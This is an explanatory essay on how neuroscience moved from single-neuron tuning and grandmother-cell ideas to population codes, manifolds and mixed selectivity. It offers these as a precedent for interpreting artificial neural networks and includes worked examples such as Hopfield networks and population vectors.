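# Single-neuron and population-level description in neuroscience as a precedent for interpreting artificial neural networks

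## Neurons, populations and levels of description

Neuroscientists explain what a brain does in two main ways. Single-neuron description gives each cell a role, such as responding to a vertical edge in one part of the visual field. Population-level description explains the joint activity of many cells, looking for patterns that no single cell displays. For most of the twentieth century the field studied cells one by one. It has since moved towards populations, and much current work tries to connect the two levels. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the behaviour of trained artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models, by their internal parts and how those parts interact. It has followed a similar course in much less time, moving from neurons to learned combinations of neurons and, in 2026, partly back to neurons. Both fields need to know when analysing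 the parts reveals the function of the whole, and when the whole can be described without reference to its parts.

### Units and their activity

A biological neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons, mostly at synapses, the junctions between cells. The signals raise or lower the voltage across its membrane. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that travels down its output fibre to other neurons. A neuron's spikes all look much alike, so researchers usually count them. A neuron that fires 20 spikes in half a second has a firing rate of 40 spikes per second.

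Estimating a firing rate involves choices, because spikes are discrete and irregular. In *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, Ebitz and Hayden (2021) drew smooth firing rates by averaging over ten repetitions of a task and blurring each spike over a few tens of milliseconds.

An artificial neuron is simpler than a biological one. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant) and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is its activation. One common function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves other sums unchanged. Suppose a neuron using this function has weights of 0.5 and −0.3 and no constant. Inputs of 2 and 1 give a sum of 0.7, which is also the activation; inputs of 1 and 3 give −0.4, so the activation is zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs. Most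 artificial neurons don't spike or carry a voltage over from one moment to the next, although researchers do build networks whose neurons do both. "Unit" is a convenient word for either kind.

A tuning curve plots a unit's average response over many trials against one property of a stimulus or movement. When an animal sees bars at different angles, a cell in its primary visual cortex might fire 40 spikes per second for a vertical bar, 15 for a bar tilted by 30 degrees and hardly any for a horizontal one. This cell's tuning curve is bell-shaped, with its peak at vertical. The curve covers only the property that the experimenter chose to vary.

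### From single cells to a state space

Westheimer (2026), in *Neural and perceptual manifolds regarded geometrically*, builds up the population view one neuron at a time. The firing rate of one neuron is a point on a line, the rates of two neurons are a point on a plane, and the rates of *n* neurons are a single point in a space with *n* axes, called the state space. If three neurons fire at 12, 5 and 30 spikes per second, their state is the point (12, 5, 30). As their rates change, the point traces a path.

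A bar rotated by 180 degrees looks the same as it did at the start, so the average activity of orientation-tuned cells also returns to where it began. As *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* describes, the responses lie on a ring in the state space, and the cells' tuning curves together determine how that ring is embedded.

Real activity usually fills only a small part of the space, because neurons share inputs and influence one another. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to find that part. If the recorded points form a cloud shaped like a surfboard, PCA first finds the direction in which they spread most, which is the board's length. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, which is the width, and finally the thickness. Dropping the thickness loses little information. In a three-neuron example from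 Ebitz and Hayden's recordings, the first component accounts for 73 percent of the variance and the first two for 93 percent, so a two-dimensional plot leaves out only 7 percent.

A point's position along such a component is a latent variable, a number that is computed from many units' activity to summarise it and is not measured directly. The activity stays near a surface called a neural manifold, which need not be flat. The Transmitter's *Neural manifolds* gives the example of a bowl, which takes up three dimensions even though two coordinates are enough to locate any point on it. PCA can fit only flat surfaces, so it would count three dimensions. *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (Humphries, 2020) therefore treats the number of dimensions from a linear method as an upper limit.

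Neuroscientists disagree about what a manifold is evidence of. Perich and Narain, in *A neural manifold view of the brain*, regard it as a biological entity, the set of collective states a population can reach given its wiring and the animal's behaviour. Humphries separates the weak position that reducing the dimensions is a useful way to make sense of too much data from the strong position that the brain actually runs a system with few variables, which many neurons encode with noise. Fehrman and Meliza (2025), in *Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold*, write the difference as two equations. In z = Gx, the researcher computes the latent variables z from the neurons' activity x. In x = Fz + noise, the latent variables generate the activity. A good fit to a low-dimensional surface is compatible with either. The surface also doesn't specify how the population's state moves along it,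 so researchers have to establish that rule, the latent dynamics, separately.

### Closed descriptions

Suppose the activity of all the units follows some rule, x(t+1) = F(x(t)), and an investigator summarises it as z = g(x). The summary is closed when there is a rule f such that z(t+1) = f(z(t)) for every possible x. Any two detailed states with the same summary must therefore lead to the same next summary. (If the system has outside inputs, f may use those too.) *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) explains that when the summary is closed, letting the units evolve and then summarising gives the same answer as summarising first and then applying f.

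The network below illustrates this with three neurons. Each neuron's next activity is a weighted sum of the current activity of all three.

| Effect on | from neuron 1 | from neuron 2 | from neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neuron 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| neuron 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| neuron 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Column sum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Total activity can serve as the summary. If neuron 1 starts at 10 and the others at zero, the next state is (5, 3, 1). If neuron 2 starts at 10 instead, the next state is (2, 4, 3). These patterns differ, but both add up to 9 because every column sums to 0.9, so a unit of activity in any neuron contributes 0.9 to the next total. The total therefore follows z(t+1) = 0.9 z(t), and someone who knew only the current total could predict every later total.

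Now suppose we raise the first entry, neuron 1's effect on itself, from 0.5 to 0.8, so that the first column sums to 1.2. Starting from (10, 0, 0), the network moves to (8, 3, 1), a total of 12, while starting from (0, 10, 0) it still moves to a total of 9. The two starting states have the same total but lead to different totals, so no rule that uses only the total can be right for both.

The altered network does have a closed summary, a weighted total that counts neuron 1 about 1.97 times, neuron 2 about 1.12 times and neuron 3 once. This total grows by roughly 2 percent per step from any starting state. A weighted total like this one is closed exactly when multiplying its weights by the network's matrix gives a multiple of the same weights. *Exact linear reduction for rational dynamical systems* (2022) proves a general version of this test for systems that change continuously. A failed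 prediction is therefore evidence against one choice of variables, and an investigator who tries only the obvious choices may give up too early.

Closure alone also doesn't make a summary useful. Keeping all three activities is closed but simplifies nothing, and a summary that is always zero is closed but carries no information. Even the total in the original network, which predicts its own future perfectly, would predict a muscle's contraction badly if neuron 3 alone drove that muscle. Pogudin and Zhang (2021), in *Interpretable exact linear reductions via positivity*, deal with this by requiring that the reduced variables still yield the quantities the investigator cares about.

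PCA ranks directions by how much the activity varies along them, not by how much they affect the next step, so it doesn't select for closure either. The 7 percent of the variance that a two-dimensional plot leaves out could contain the difference that determines where the activity goes.

Brains are noisy, so a usable definition has to allow for chance. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) call a summary informationally closed when its future can be forecast as well from its own history as from the full history of the parts. They prove that this is equivalent to a form of causal closure, in which an experimenter can make every intervention that matters to the summary at the level of the summary, without checking the details underneath. The guarantee about interventions holds only if the experimenter observes the whole system. This condition is hard to meet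 in neuroscience, where a brain area has hundreds of millions of neurons and even a large recording covers only thousands. With real data, the practical question is how much the forecast improves when the details of the units are added back.

### Different parts, same function

A second three-neuron network has no connections between its neurons, and each neuron keeps 0.9 of its own activity at each step. Starting from (10, 0, 0), this network moves to (9, 0, 0) while the original moves to (5, 3, 1), but the totals in the two networks match at every step. Biologists use the word degeneracy when structurally different components or settings yield the same output. The best-studied case is a small circuit in the crab's stomach that can produce nearly the same rhythm with very different settings of its cells and synapses. Philosophers use the broader term multiple realizability for the possibility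 that physically different arrangements carry out the same function.

Neither idea implies closure. A spring-driven clock and a battery clock both tell the time, but the position of the hands does not predict when either will stop, because that depends on the tension left in the spring or the charge left in the battery.

Whether two systems count as performing the same function depends on the level of description. The vision scientist David Marr set out the usual three levels in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (1982), using the example of a supermarket cash register. The top level describes what the machine computes and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on splitting them into two piles, and a refund cancels a purchase. Those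 conditions define addition. The middle level describes the algorithm and how its inputs and outputs are represented. The register might use decimal digits, add the rightmost ones first and carry. The bottom level describes the implementation, meaning the physical parts. A child with a pencil can follow the same algorithm as the register's wires and transistors. Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, since the hardware affects which algorithms are practical but leaves a wide choice.

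Marr's levels are distinct from scale, though the two are easy to confuse. Recording ten thousand neurons instead of one does not by itself bring a description closer to the algorithmic level. A population's path through state space describes part of an algorithm only once researchers can say what its variables represent and what steps they carry out.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about neurons and populations tend to conflate three questions: whether single units are enough to explain a function, whether some description of the population is closed, and whether studying the units leads an investigator to the higher-level function.

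Whether units suffice depends on how much their description includes. Tuning curves alone leave out the connections. A description that includes every weight and every input determines the whole future of the three-neuron network, both before and after the change to its first entry, even though the total was closed only before the change. So units described this fully can suffice whether or not a given summary is closed.

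The units still matter when a summary is closed. The factor of 0.9 comes from the weights, and changing one weight ruined the prediction. Explaining why a population-level rule holds, or what kind of damage would break it, requires examining the units. Marr makes a similar point about gas in a bottle. Physicists explain its temperature and pressure without writing an equation for each particle, but they still have to show that this explanation agrees with a description of the particles.

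Rosas and colleagues point out that even a full description of a system's parts and their interactions may not help anyone discover its higher levels, and they cite the opacity of deep learning models. Marr had similarly expected that someone recording from single elements of a conventional computer would be unlikely to discern what any of them was doing. Neuroscientists later tried something close to this on a microprocessor. A computer's elements and wiring determine its behaviour, so an investigator's failure to find the function may reflect poor methods and is weak evidence that the parts are insufficient.

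An investigator can even have a closed description without understanding it. Pogudin and Zhang discuss a model of a protein with several binding sites, each of which can be in four states. With four sites the model has 258 variables, and software reduces it exactly to six. In the two-site version, the software's developers could make no physical sense of one of the six, although the reduced model's predictions were exact. Pogudin and Zhang rewrote the variables so that four of them count the binding sites in each state, which made the meaning clear.

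The reverse can also happen, when researchers have some idea of a function long before they have a rule for the population. Cells tuned to the orientation of edges gave them a strong hint about what the visual cortex does. It is less certain how much such hints can explain. Marr considered the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother, and doubted that finding one would explain much. It would show that the cell exists, but not why it exists or how the outputs of earlier cells could produce it.

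## The single neuron as the unit of explanation, 1888 to 2005

The idea that the neuron is the brain's basic unit began in anatomy. In 1873 the Italian anatomist Camillo Golgi published a stain that blackens a few cells in a slice of brain and leaves the rest clear, so that a microscopist can follow a single cell's branches. From 1888 the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal used this stain to argue that neurons are separate cells whose branches end close to one another without joining. Golgi thought that the branches of different cells fused into one continuous net. Most anatomists soon sided with Cajal, though nobody saw the gap between two neurons until the 1950s, with electron microscopes.

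The name "neuron doctrine" now covers both this anatomical claim and a later claim about function, that explaining the brain means explaining what its individual neurons do. Hardcastle (2017), in *Neuron doctrine*, includes both in one definition, that neurons are the fundamental units of the nervous system and that understanding their activity is enough to understand the brain. But the anatomical claim could be true even if the functional one is false. In the previous section's three-neuron network, for example, the neurons are separate, but the rule for their total depends on how they connect.

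The English physiologist Charles Sherrington helped move the neuron doctrine from anatomy to function. According to *The butterfly and the loom* (Douglas and Martin, 2007), he saw the neuron as the functional unit that integrated excitatory and inhibitory input. He didn't extend this view to perception. In 1940 he considered whether the senses might converge on a single "pontifical" cell, but preferred the idea of what he called a "million-fold democracy" of cells.

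### What a single electrode can find

The functional doctrine gained support with the microelectrode, a wire or glass tube with a tip fine enough to pick up one cell's spikes. A physiologist could lower it into the brain, find a cell and try one stimulus after another. This produced a detailed record of that cell's responses but no information about what thousands of its neighbours were doing at the same moment, so the natural question was which stimulus the cell responded to most strongly.

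A description of a cell in the visual system starts with its receptive field, the patch of the retina where a change in light alters the cell's firing. Physiologists had mapped these fields in the frog with small spots of light. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) suspected that the spots were misleading, because a frog will starve among motionless insects but leap at almost any small thing that moves like one. So they placed a frog in front of a grey aluminium hemisphere and used a magnet behind it to slide discs, squares and other objects across the animal's view, while recording from single fibres of the optic nerve.

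They found four main kinds of fibre. One fires for a sharp edge, moving or still, one for a moving edge, and one for dimming. The fourth, the "net convexity detector", fires for a small dark object with a curved or cornered boundary. Such a fibre fired when a dark square crossed its field corner first, but not when a straight side led. It didn't respond when they waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. Cutting the light to about a three-hundredth of its strength made little difference.

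Later writers called these fibres bug detectors. Horace Barlow, a British physiologist who had worked on the same cells, didn't believe much of this at first, and thought that his colleague Keffer Hartline didn't either. But by 1969, in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, Barlow was describing the frog's retina as performing "feature extraction", which engineers had come to see as a necessary first step in recognising patterns. Lettvin and colleagues had matched the fibres to the frog's known habits, but the frog lay still throughout the recordings, and they did not test whether firing in the fibres makes a frog snap at a fly.

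### Why a tuned cell looked like an explanation

In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) described cells in the first area of the cortex to receive visual signals. They recorded from several hundred cells in 24 anaesthetised cats and based their findings on 45 cells, each studied for two to nine hours. One cell fired weakly when a small spot of light fell on the centre of its receptive field, and not at all when a large spot covered the whole field. It fired strongly in response to a narrow vertical slit of light but did not respond to a horizontal one.

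Hubel and Wiesel could explain this pattern by the layout of the cell's field, which had a long vertical strip where light excited the cell and a region on either side where light inhibited it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field has three columns of three patches. Light on a patch in the middle column adds 2 to the cell's input, and light on a patch in either outer column subtracts 1. A small central spot gives 2, and a vertical slit along the middle column gives 6. A horizontal slit across the middle gives −1 + 2 − 1, or zero, and a spot covering all nine patches gives 6 − 6, also zero. An artificial neuron computes the same kind of sum.

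A tuned cell looked like an explanation largely because its tuning matched something useful in the world and followed from a plausible arrangement of inputs. It also seemed possible to explain more selective cells in the same way. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that cells tuned to slits and boundaries might converge on later cells that need more complicated stimuli, and in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962) they tried to explain on anatomical grounds how cortical fields are built up. In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski expected single "gnostic" units at the top of the hierarchy to stand for whole perceptions, such as a familiar face. Within a few years Charles Gross and colleagues had found cells in the monkey's temporal cortex that responded best to faces, although a typical face cell fired for several different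 faces.

In their original work, Hubel and Wiesel warned that 45 cells was a small sample, and that their electrodes might have missed smaller cells and any that were silent without a stimulus. A cell's preference also needs explaining, even if it helps explain other things. After physiologists had found cells that fire for movement in one direction and not the other, Barlow and Levick (1965), in *The Mechanism of Directionally Selective Units in Rabbit's Retina*, still had to investigate how the cells do this.

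### Barlow's five dogmas

Barlow gave the functional doctrine its best-known statement in 1972, in a paper called *Single Units and Sensation: A Neuron Doctrine for Perceptual Psychology?* Its abstract, which Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces, sets out five propositions that Barlow called "speculative dogmas". In plainer words:

1. To understand what the nervous system does, look at how cells interact. Larger and smaller scales are the wrong place to look.
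2. The senses represent a stimulus as completely as they can while keeping as few neurons active as possible.
3. Each sensory neuron has a trigger feature, the pattern that makes it fire. Development and experience fit these features to patterns that recur in the world.
4. A perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of the very many high-level neurons. Each of these stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word.
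5. The faster such a neuron fires, the more certain it is that its trigger feature is present.

The first dogma is about explanation and the rest are about how the brain codes what it senses, and either claim could be wrong without the other being wrong. If perception turned out to involve most of the cells in an area, the fourth dogma would be false, but a full account of each cell and its connections might still explain how the area works. In the body of the paper Barlow put the claim about explanation more strongly, writing that a description of a single cell's activity, its influence on other cells and its response to their influence is complete enough for a functional understanding. Such a description includes the cell's connections, so it covers much more than a list of tuning curves.

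In the epilogue to *Vision*, Marr objected that even this generous version of the dogma leaves out the top one of his three levels, which covers what is being computed and why. He accepted that the brain has no further observer of the cells' activity, so that activity is the ultimate correlate of perception.

### Grandmother cells and cardinal cells

Critics often treated Barlow's view as a belief in grandmother cells. The name comes from a story that Jerry Lettvin, who worked on the frog experiments, told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in about 1969. In the story, a fictional Russian surgeon removes all of the several thousand neurons that represent a patient's mother, then turns to grandmothers. The story grew into a caricature in which exactly one cell stands for each person or object and responds to nothing else. The caricature is easy to object to, because the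 death of one cell would erase the representation of a grandmother, and an experimenter would have almost no chance of finding the right cell among billions.

Lettvin and Konorski had both proposed more than one cell per concept. Barlow made a different proposal, replacing the pontifical cell with a college of cardinals, a few active cells that each contribute something substantial. Combinations of cells can represent more objects than single cells can. If 1,000 cells each stand for one object, they can represent 1,000 objects, but there are about 166 million ways to choose three active cells out of 1,000. Neuroscientists call an arrangement like Barlow's a sparse code, because any one stimulus activates a small fraction of the cells.

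### One person across many pictures

The most striking evidence for highly selective cells came from people. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of patients with severe epilepsy to find where seizures start, and fine wires at the electrode tips can record single neurons. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight such patients over 21 sessions for *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus. In a morning session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. For later sessions, the researchers collected three to eight different views of whatever had made a cell respond.

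The researchers recorded 993 units: 343 single neurons and 650 "multi-units", each the combined signal of a few cells that could not be separated. Of the 993, 132 responded to at least one picture, and these responded on average to only 2.8 percent of the pictures shown. The researchers then tested for invariance, meaning that a unit responds to different pictures of the same thing. They measured how well a unit's spike count separated pictures of, say, one actress from all the others, and required it to do better than in 99 comparisons with randomly chosen sets of pictures. Fifty-one units passed: 38 for particular people, six for landmarks, five for animals and two for foods.

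One neuron in the hippocampus fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and for none of the other 80, which included pictures of her with Brad Pitt. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, Berry in costume as Catwoman and her written name. A multi-unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House, suggesting that the response depended on what the patient thought the building was. Only eight of the 132 responsive units fired selectively for both a person or object and its name.

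Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that they had found grandmother cells. Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. The sessions lasted about half an hour and covered a tiny part of what a patient could recognise. If each cell had only one preferred object, the researchers would have been very lucky to find so many.

### The pictures nobody showed

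In 2006, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues turned this last point into a calculation in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*. Suppose a given cell responds to a fraction *a* of all the things a person can recognise. The chance that it responds to *s* out of *S* pictures is proportional to *a*^*s* (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *s*). If every value of *a* was equally likely beforehand, the same expression gives the relative probability of each value after the responses are recorded.

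Suppose a cell responds to exactly one picture in 100. The most probable value of *a* is then 1 percent, and the formula gives a 95 percent probability that *a* is below about 4.6 percent. If the person recognises 10,000 things, the cell would respond to 100 of them at the first value and about 460 at the second. A cell that looks perfectly selective in the laboratory may therefore respond to hundreds of things it was not tested on.

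Waydo and colleagues extended the method to cells recorded together and applied it to 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. Using the 2005 paper's threshold for a response, they estimated the average value of *a* at 0.54 percent. With roughly a billion neurons in the two medial temporal lobes, a typical picture would activate about five million. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 kinds of object, each neuron would respond to between 50 and 150 of them. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures, and 7.9 of the units responded. If each cell had responded to only one thing in 10,000, a session would have produced about 0.4 responsive units. The comparison is rough, because familiar pictures and pictures chosen for having already produced responses raise the count.

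For their estimate, Waydo and colleagues assumed that the pictures were independent and all the cells equally selective, but the data only partly fit these assumptions. The assumptions led them to predict about 16 responsive units per session, twice as many as they found, although the number of pictures that produced a response was close to the prediction. Showing several views of one person probably accounts for part of the mismatch, since a cell that responds to one view is likely to respond to the next. Many cells near an electrode also never fire during a session, and counting them would lower the estimate of *a*. For this reason, and because the pictures were familiar, Waydo and colleagues regarded their figure as an upper bound. Alternatively, the cells may signal how familiar or recent something is, and each might then respond to only one or a few of the perhaps hundreds of things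 that the memory system is currently tracking. Even so, a typical picture would activate millions of cells.

Barlow was partly right about these cells. A small proportion are active at once, and each one's firing is highly informative. But each picture activates millions of them, and a response from one cell narrows down what the patient is seeing without identifying it.

### What selectivity shows about a cell's role

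Selectivity is good evidence that information is present in a usable form. An experimenter who knows the Aniston cell's preferences can read information from its spikes that would take a great many retinal cells to reveal, and earlier stages of the brain must already have discarded differences in pose, clothing and lighting. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish this claim from two others that need their own evidence: that later stages use the information, and that the cell performs a particular operation on it.

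Concept cells show that knowing what a neuron responds to is not enough to establish its role. A cell that fires for Jennifer Aniston may not be part of how the patient recognises her. Quian Quiroga and colleagues pointed out that patients who have lost the medial temporal lobe on both sides, and with it these cells, do not generally have trouble perceiving images. They suggested that the cells help to turn perceptions into lasting memories. Later work by Rey, Gori and colleagues, in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, fits this view because the cells tend not to represent sensory detail, which a full memory would have to draw from the neocortex.

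Silencing or stimulating cells gives better evidence of their role, and such experiments have confirmed that face-selective cells contribute to face perception. But interventions can also mislead. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing one brain region disrupted song immediately, while permanently destroying it caused only a passing deficit. Song was disrupted because the sudden silencing upset circuits downstream.

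Searching for selective cells also reveals little about cells with no obvious preference. In the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and flexible behaviour, researchers excluded every individually selective neuron and could still identify what task an animal was doing from the activity of the remaining neurons.

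## Population codes and the population doctrine, 1982 to 2021

If researchers can tell which task an animal is doing from cells that individually show no preference for either task, the information must lie in how the cells' activity combines. Theorists had models of this long before physiologists could look for it. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), the physicist John Hopfield asked whether many simple neurons could compute something useful together without anyone designing the circuit, much as the atoms in a magnet line up in regions. His example was a memory that should recover a whole bibliographic entry from a fragment, even a misspelt one.

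### Memory as a stable pattern

In Hopfield's network each neuron is on (1) or off (0), and the weight *T*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. At random moments each neuron adds up the weights from all the neurons that are on. It switches on if the sum is above zero and off if the sum is below zero. The weights come from the memories themselves:

*T*ᵢⱼ = Σₛ (2*V*ᵢˢ − 1)(2*V*ⱼˢ − 1)

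Here *V*ᵢˢ is the state of neuron *i* in memory *s*. Each memory adds 1 to the weight between two neurons if their states match in that memory, and subtracts 1 if they differ.

Suppose five neurons store one memory, in which neurons 1, 2 and 3 are on and neurons 4 and 5 are off. The network starts with two errors: neuron 3 is off and neuron 4 is on. Neuron 3 receives +1 from neuron 1, +1 from neuron 2 and −1 from neuron 4, so it switches on. Neuron 4 receives only negative inputs, so it switches off. The network is now in the stored state and stays there.

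Hopfield proved that a network like this must come to rest if the weight between any two units is the same in both directions. He defined an energy, *E* = −½ Σ *T*ᵢⱼ*V*ᵢ*V*ⱼ, and showed that it falls every time a unit switches. In the example it falls from 1 to −3. Stored memories are resting states at low points of the energy, and they are called attractors because nearby states lead to them.

When the network stores several memories, each weight is a sum over all of them, so no neuron or connection is dedicated to one memory. In simulations with 100 neurons, the network held five random memories almost perfectly. With 15 memories, about half settled into states with fewer than five errors, and the rest drifted far away. Hopfield put the limit at about 0.15 memories per neuron. Unlike a single grandmother cell, the network also tolerated damage, and errors rose slowly as connections failed.

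In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland and their colleagues built a research programme on a similar idea in the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing*. Their models used distributed representations, in which each thing corresponds to a pattern across many units and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. The models showed that a brain could work this way, but physiologists still had to find out whether any brain does.

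### Adding up tuned cells

The best-known population code in physiology began with tuning curves. Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal population coding of movement direction*, studied the part of the monkey's motor cortex that controls the arm. Each cell there fires fastest for reaches in one preferred direction and progressively more slowly for reaches further away from it. The tuning is so broad that one cell's firing gives only a rough idea of the movement, yet a monkey can control its arm very precisely. Georgopoulos and his colleagues treated each cell as an arrow and added the arrows:

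**P**(*M*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(*M*) **C**ᵢ

**C**ᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in cell *i*'s preferred direction, *w*ᵢ(*M*) is the change in the cell's firing rate during movement *M*, and the sum **P**(*M*) is the population vector.

Suppose three cells prefer 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and each cell's rate changes by the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the movement. For a movement at 60 degrees, the rates change by 0.5, 0.5 and −1.

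| Preferred direction | Change in rate | Contribution along 0° | Contribution along 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 120° | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.43 |
| 240° | −1 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Sum | | 0.75 | 1.30 |

The sum points to 60 degrees, although no cell prefers that direction. The cell that prefers the opposite direction contributes most, by firing less. The result is exact because the preferred directions are evenly spaced. Without the cell that prefers 120 degrees, the sum of the other two would point to about 41 degrees. Such gaps matter less in large populations. Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*, used 475 cells to recover the direction of reaches in three dimensions.

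This is only a weak claim for populations. An experimenter can establish what each cell means without recording any other cell, and the population signal is an average of the cells' contributions. MacLean and Hatsopoulos, in *Coding in Large-Scale Cortical Populations*, therefore class the population vector as a single-neuron-level code. They contrast it with ensemble-level codes, in which relationships between neurons also carry information. They compare an ensemble-level code to the number 12, which depends on the digits 1 and 2 but means something that neither digit means alone. The population vector counts against Barlow's idea that a few active cells carry each message, but it is compatible with his view that cells are the right level of explanation.

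Averaging also works less well when cells share noise. If the correlation between the noise of every pair of cells is 0.1, averaging 100 cells removes only as much noise as averaging about nine independent ones, and averaging more cells can never remove more noise than averaging ten independent ones. MacLean and Hatsopoulos add that some patterns of shared noise help to distinguish stimuli, so a researcher has to measure the correlations to know their effect.

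Successful decoding also does not show that the brain uses the information. In *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code*, deCharms and Zador (2000) imagine two neurons that respond identically to motion, one of which has no output fibre and so cannot affect what the animal does.

### Cells that mix several variables

A cell has mixed selectivity when its firing depends on more than one aspect of a task. The selectivity is linear if the effects of those aspects add up, and nonlinear if they don't, as when a cell responds to a picture only while the animal is doing one particular task.

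Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed recordings from the lateral prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing two memory tasks. In both tasks, a monkey saw two pictures in turn, with a one-second delay after each. In the recognition task, it then saw another sequence and had to indicate whether the two sequences matched. In the recall task, it had to choose the original pictures, in order, from an array of three. Rigotti and colleagues removed single-cell selectivity for an aspect of the task from the data and could still decode that aspect from the population.

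This is possible because a cell can respond differently to individual pictures in the two tasks and still have the same average rate in both. For example, it might fire more for a dog during recall and more for a cup during recognition. Its rate alone would not reveal the task, but it would distinguish recall from recognition when combined with the activity of other cells that indicate which picture the monkey saw.

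Nonlinear mixtures also let later cells do more with a weighted sum. Suppose an animal should respond to a light or a tone but not to both together, a rule called exclusive-or. Cell A fires for the light and cell B for the tone, and a later cell triggers a response when a weighted sum of their firing exceeds a threshold. The light alone and the tone alone must each trigger the response, so each cell's weight must exceed the threshold. The threshold cannot be negative, because the animal should not respond when there is no stimulus. The sum of the two weights therefore also exceeds the threshold, and the animal wrongly responds to the pair.

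A cell that adds the effects of light and tone doesn't help, because the later cell could already form that sum. A cell C that fires only for the combination does:

| Stimulus | A | B | C | A + B − 2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| light | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| tone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.5 now gives the right answer in all four situations. In state space, A and B alone place the situations at the corners of a flat square, and C lifts one corner out of the plane. There are 16 ways to divide four situations into "respond" and "don't respond". A weighted sum of A and B can produce 14 of them, and adding C makes all 16 possible. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) use this kind of argument to explain why a brain might benefit from many dimensions. They argue that highly specialised cells give a low-dimensional representation, which limits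 the responses a linear readout can generate.

Rigotti and colleagues estimated the dimensionality of the real population in a similar way, by counting how many such divisions a linear classifier could learn from the recordings. The dimensionality was higher when the monkeys answered correctly than when they made mistakes. The difference depended on the nonlinear part of the cells' responses, which fits the idea that the monkeys needed those mixtures to do the task.

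The error trials could have other explanations, however. Ebitz and Hayden point out that a classifier can fail because the responses are noisier, even if no dimension has disappeared, and that animals sometimes make errors because they are exploring, which increases noise. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports more specific evidence from mice that chose a turn by combining two cues according to an exclusive-or rule. After identical cues, cells in the retrosplenial cortex carried 86 percent less information about the exclusive-or combination when the mice chose wrongly than when they chose correctly. This links the combination closely to the choice, though only an intervention could show that the mice used it.

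Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, found nonlinear mixed selectivity more often in the prefrontal than in the parietal cortex of monkeys doing a working-memory task. A population code that suits one area may therefore be a poor guide to another.

### How a population can ignore evidence

Decoding shows what information a population carries. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues wanted to explain what a population does with that information. They trained two macaques, A and F, to watch a cloud of moving red and green dots and judge either the main direction of motion or the main colour. A cue indicated which to judge, so the same dots could require different answers. The monkeys answered by looking at one of two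 targets.

The usual hypothesis was that the brain filters out irrelevant evidence before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. Mante and colleagues combined recordings of 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-units into one state space. Single neurons typically responded to mixtures of the task variables. The researchers kept the first 12 principal components of the population's activity and used regression to find axes for choice, motion, colour and context.

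In monkey A, strong irrelevant motion moved the population's activity further along the motion axis than moderate relevant motion did, but it barely affected the monkey's choices. Filtering out irrelevant motion could not explain this. The motion and choice axes also each pointed in nearly the same direction in both contexts, so the brain was not simply turning one axis towards the other when motion was relevant.

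To look for another mechanism, the researchers trained an artificial network whose neurons feed activity back to one another. They specified the correct answers but not how the network should reach them. The trained network reproduced the main features of the monkeys' population activity. Because the researchers could inspect every weight, they could work out how the network kept some evidence from affecting its answers.

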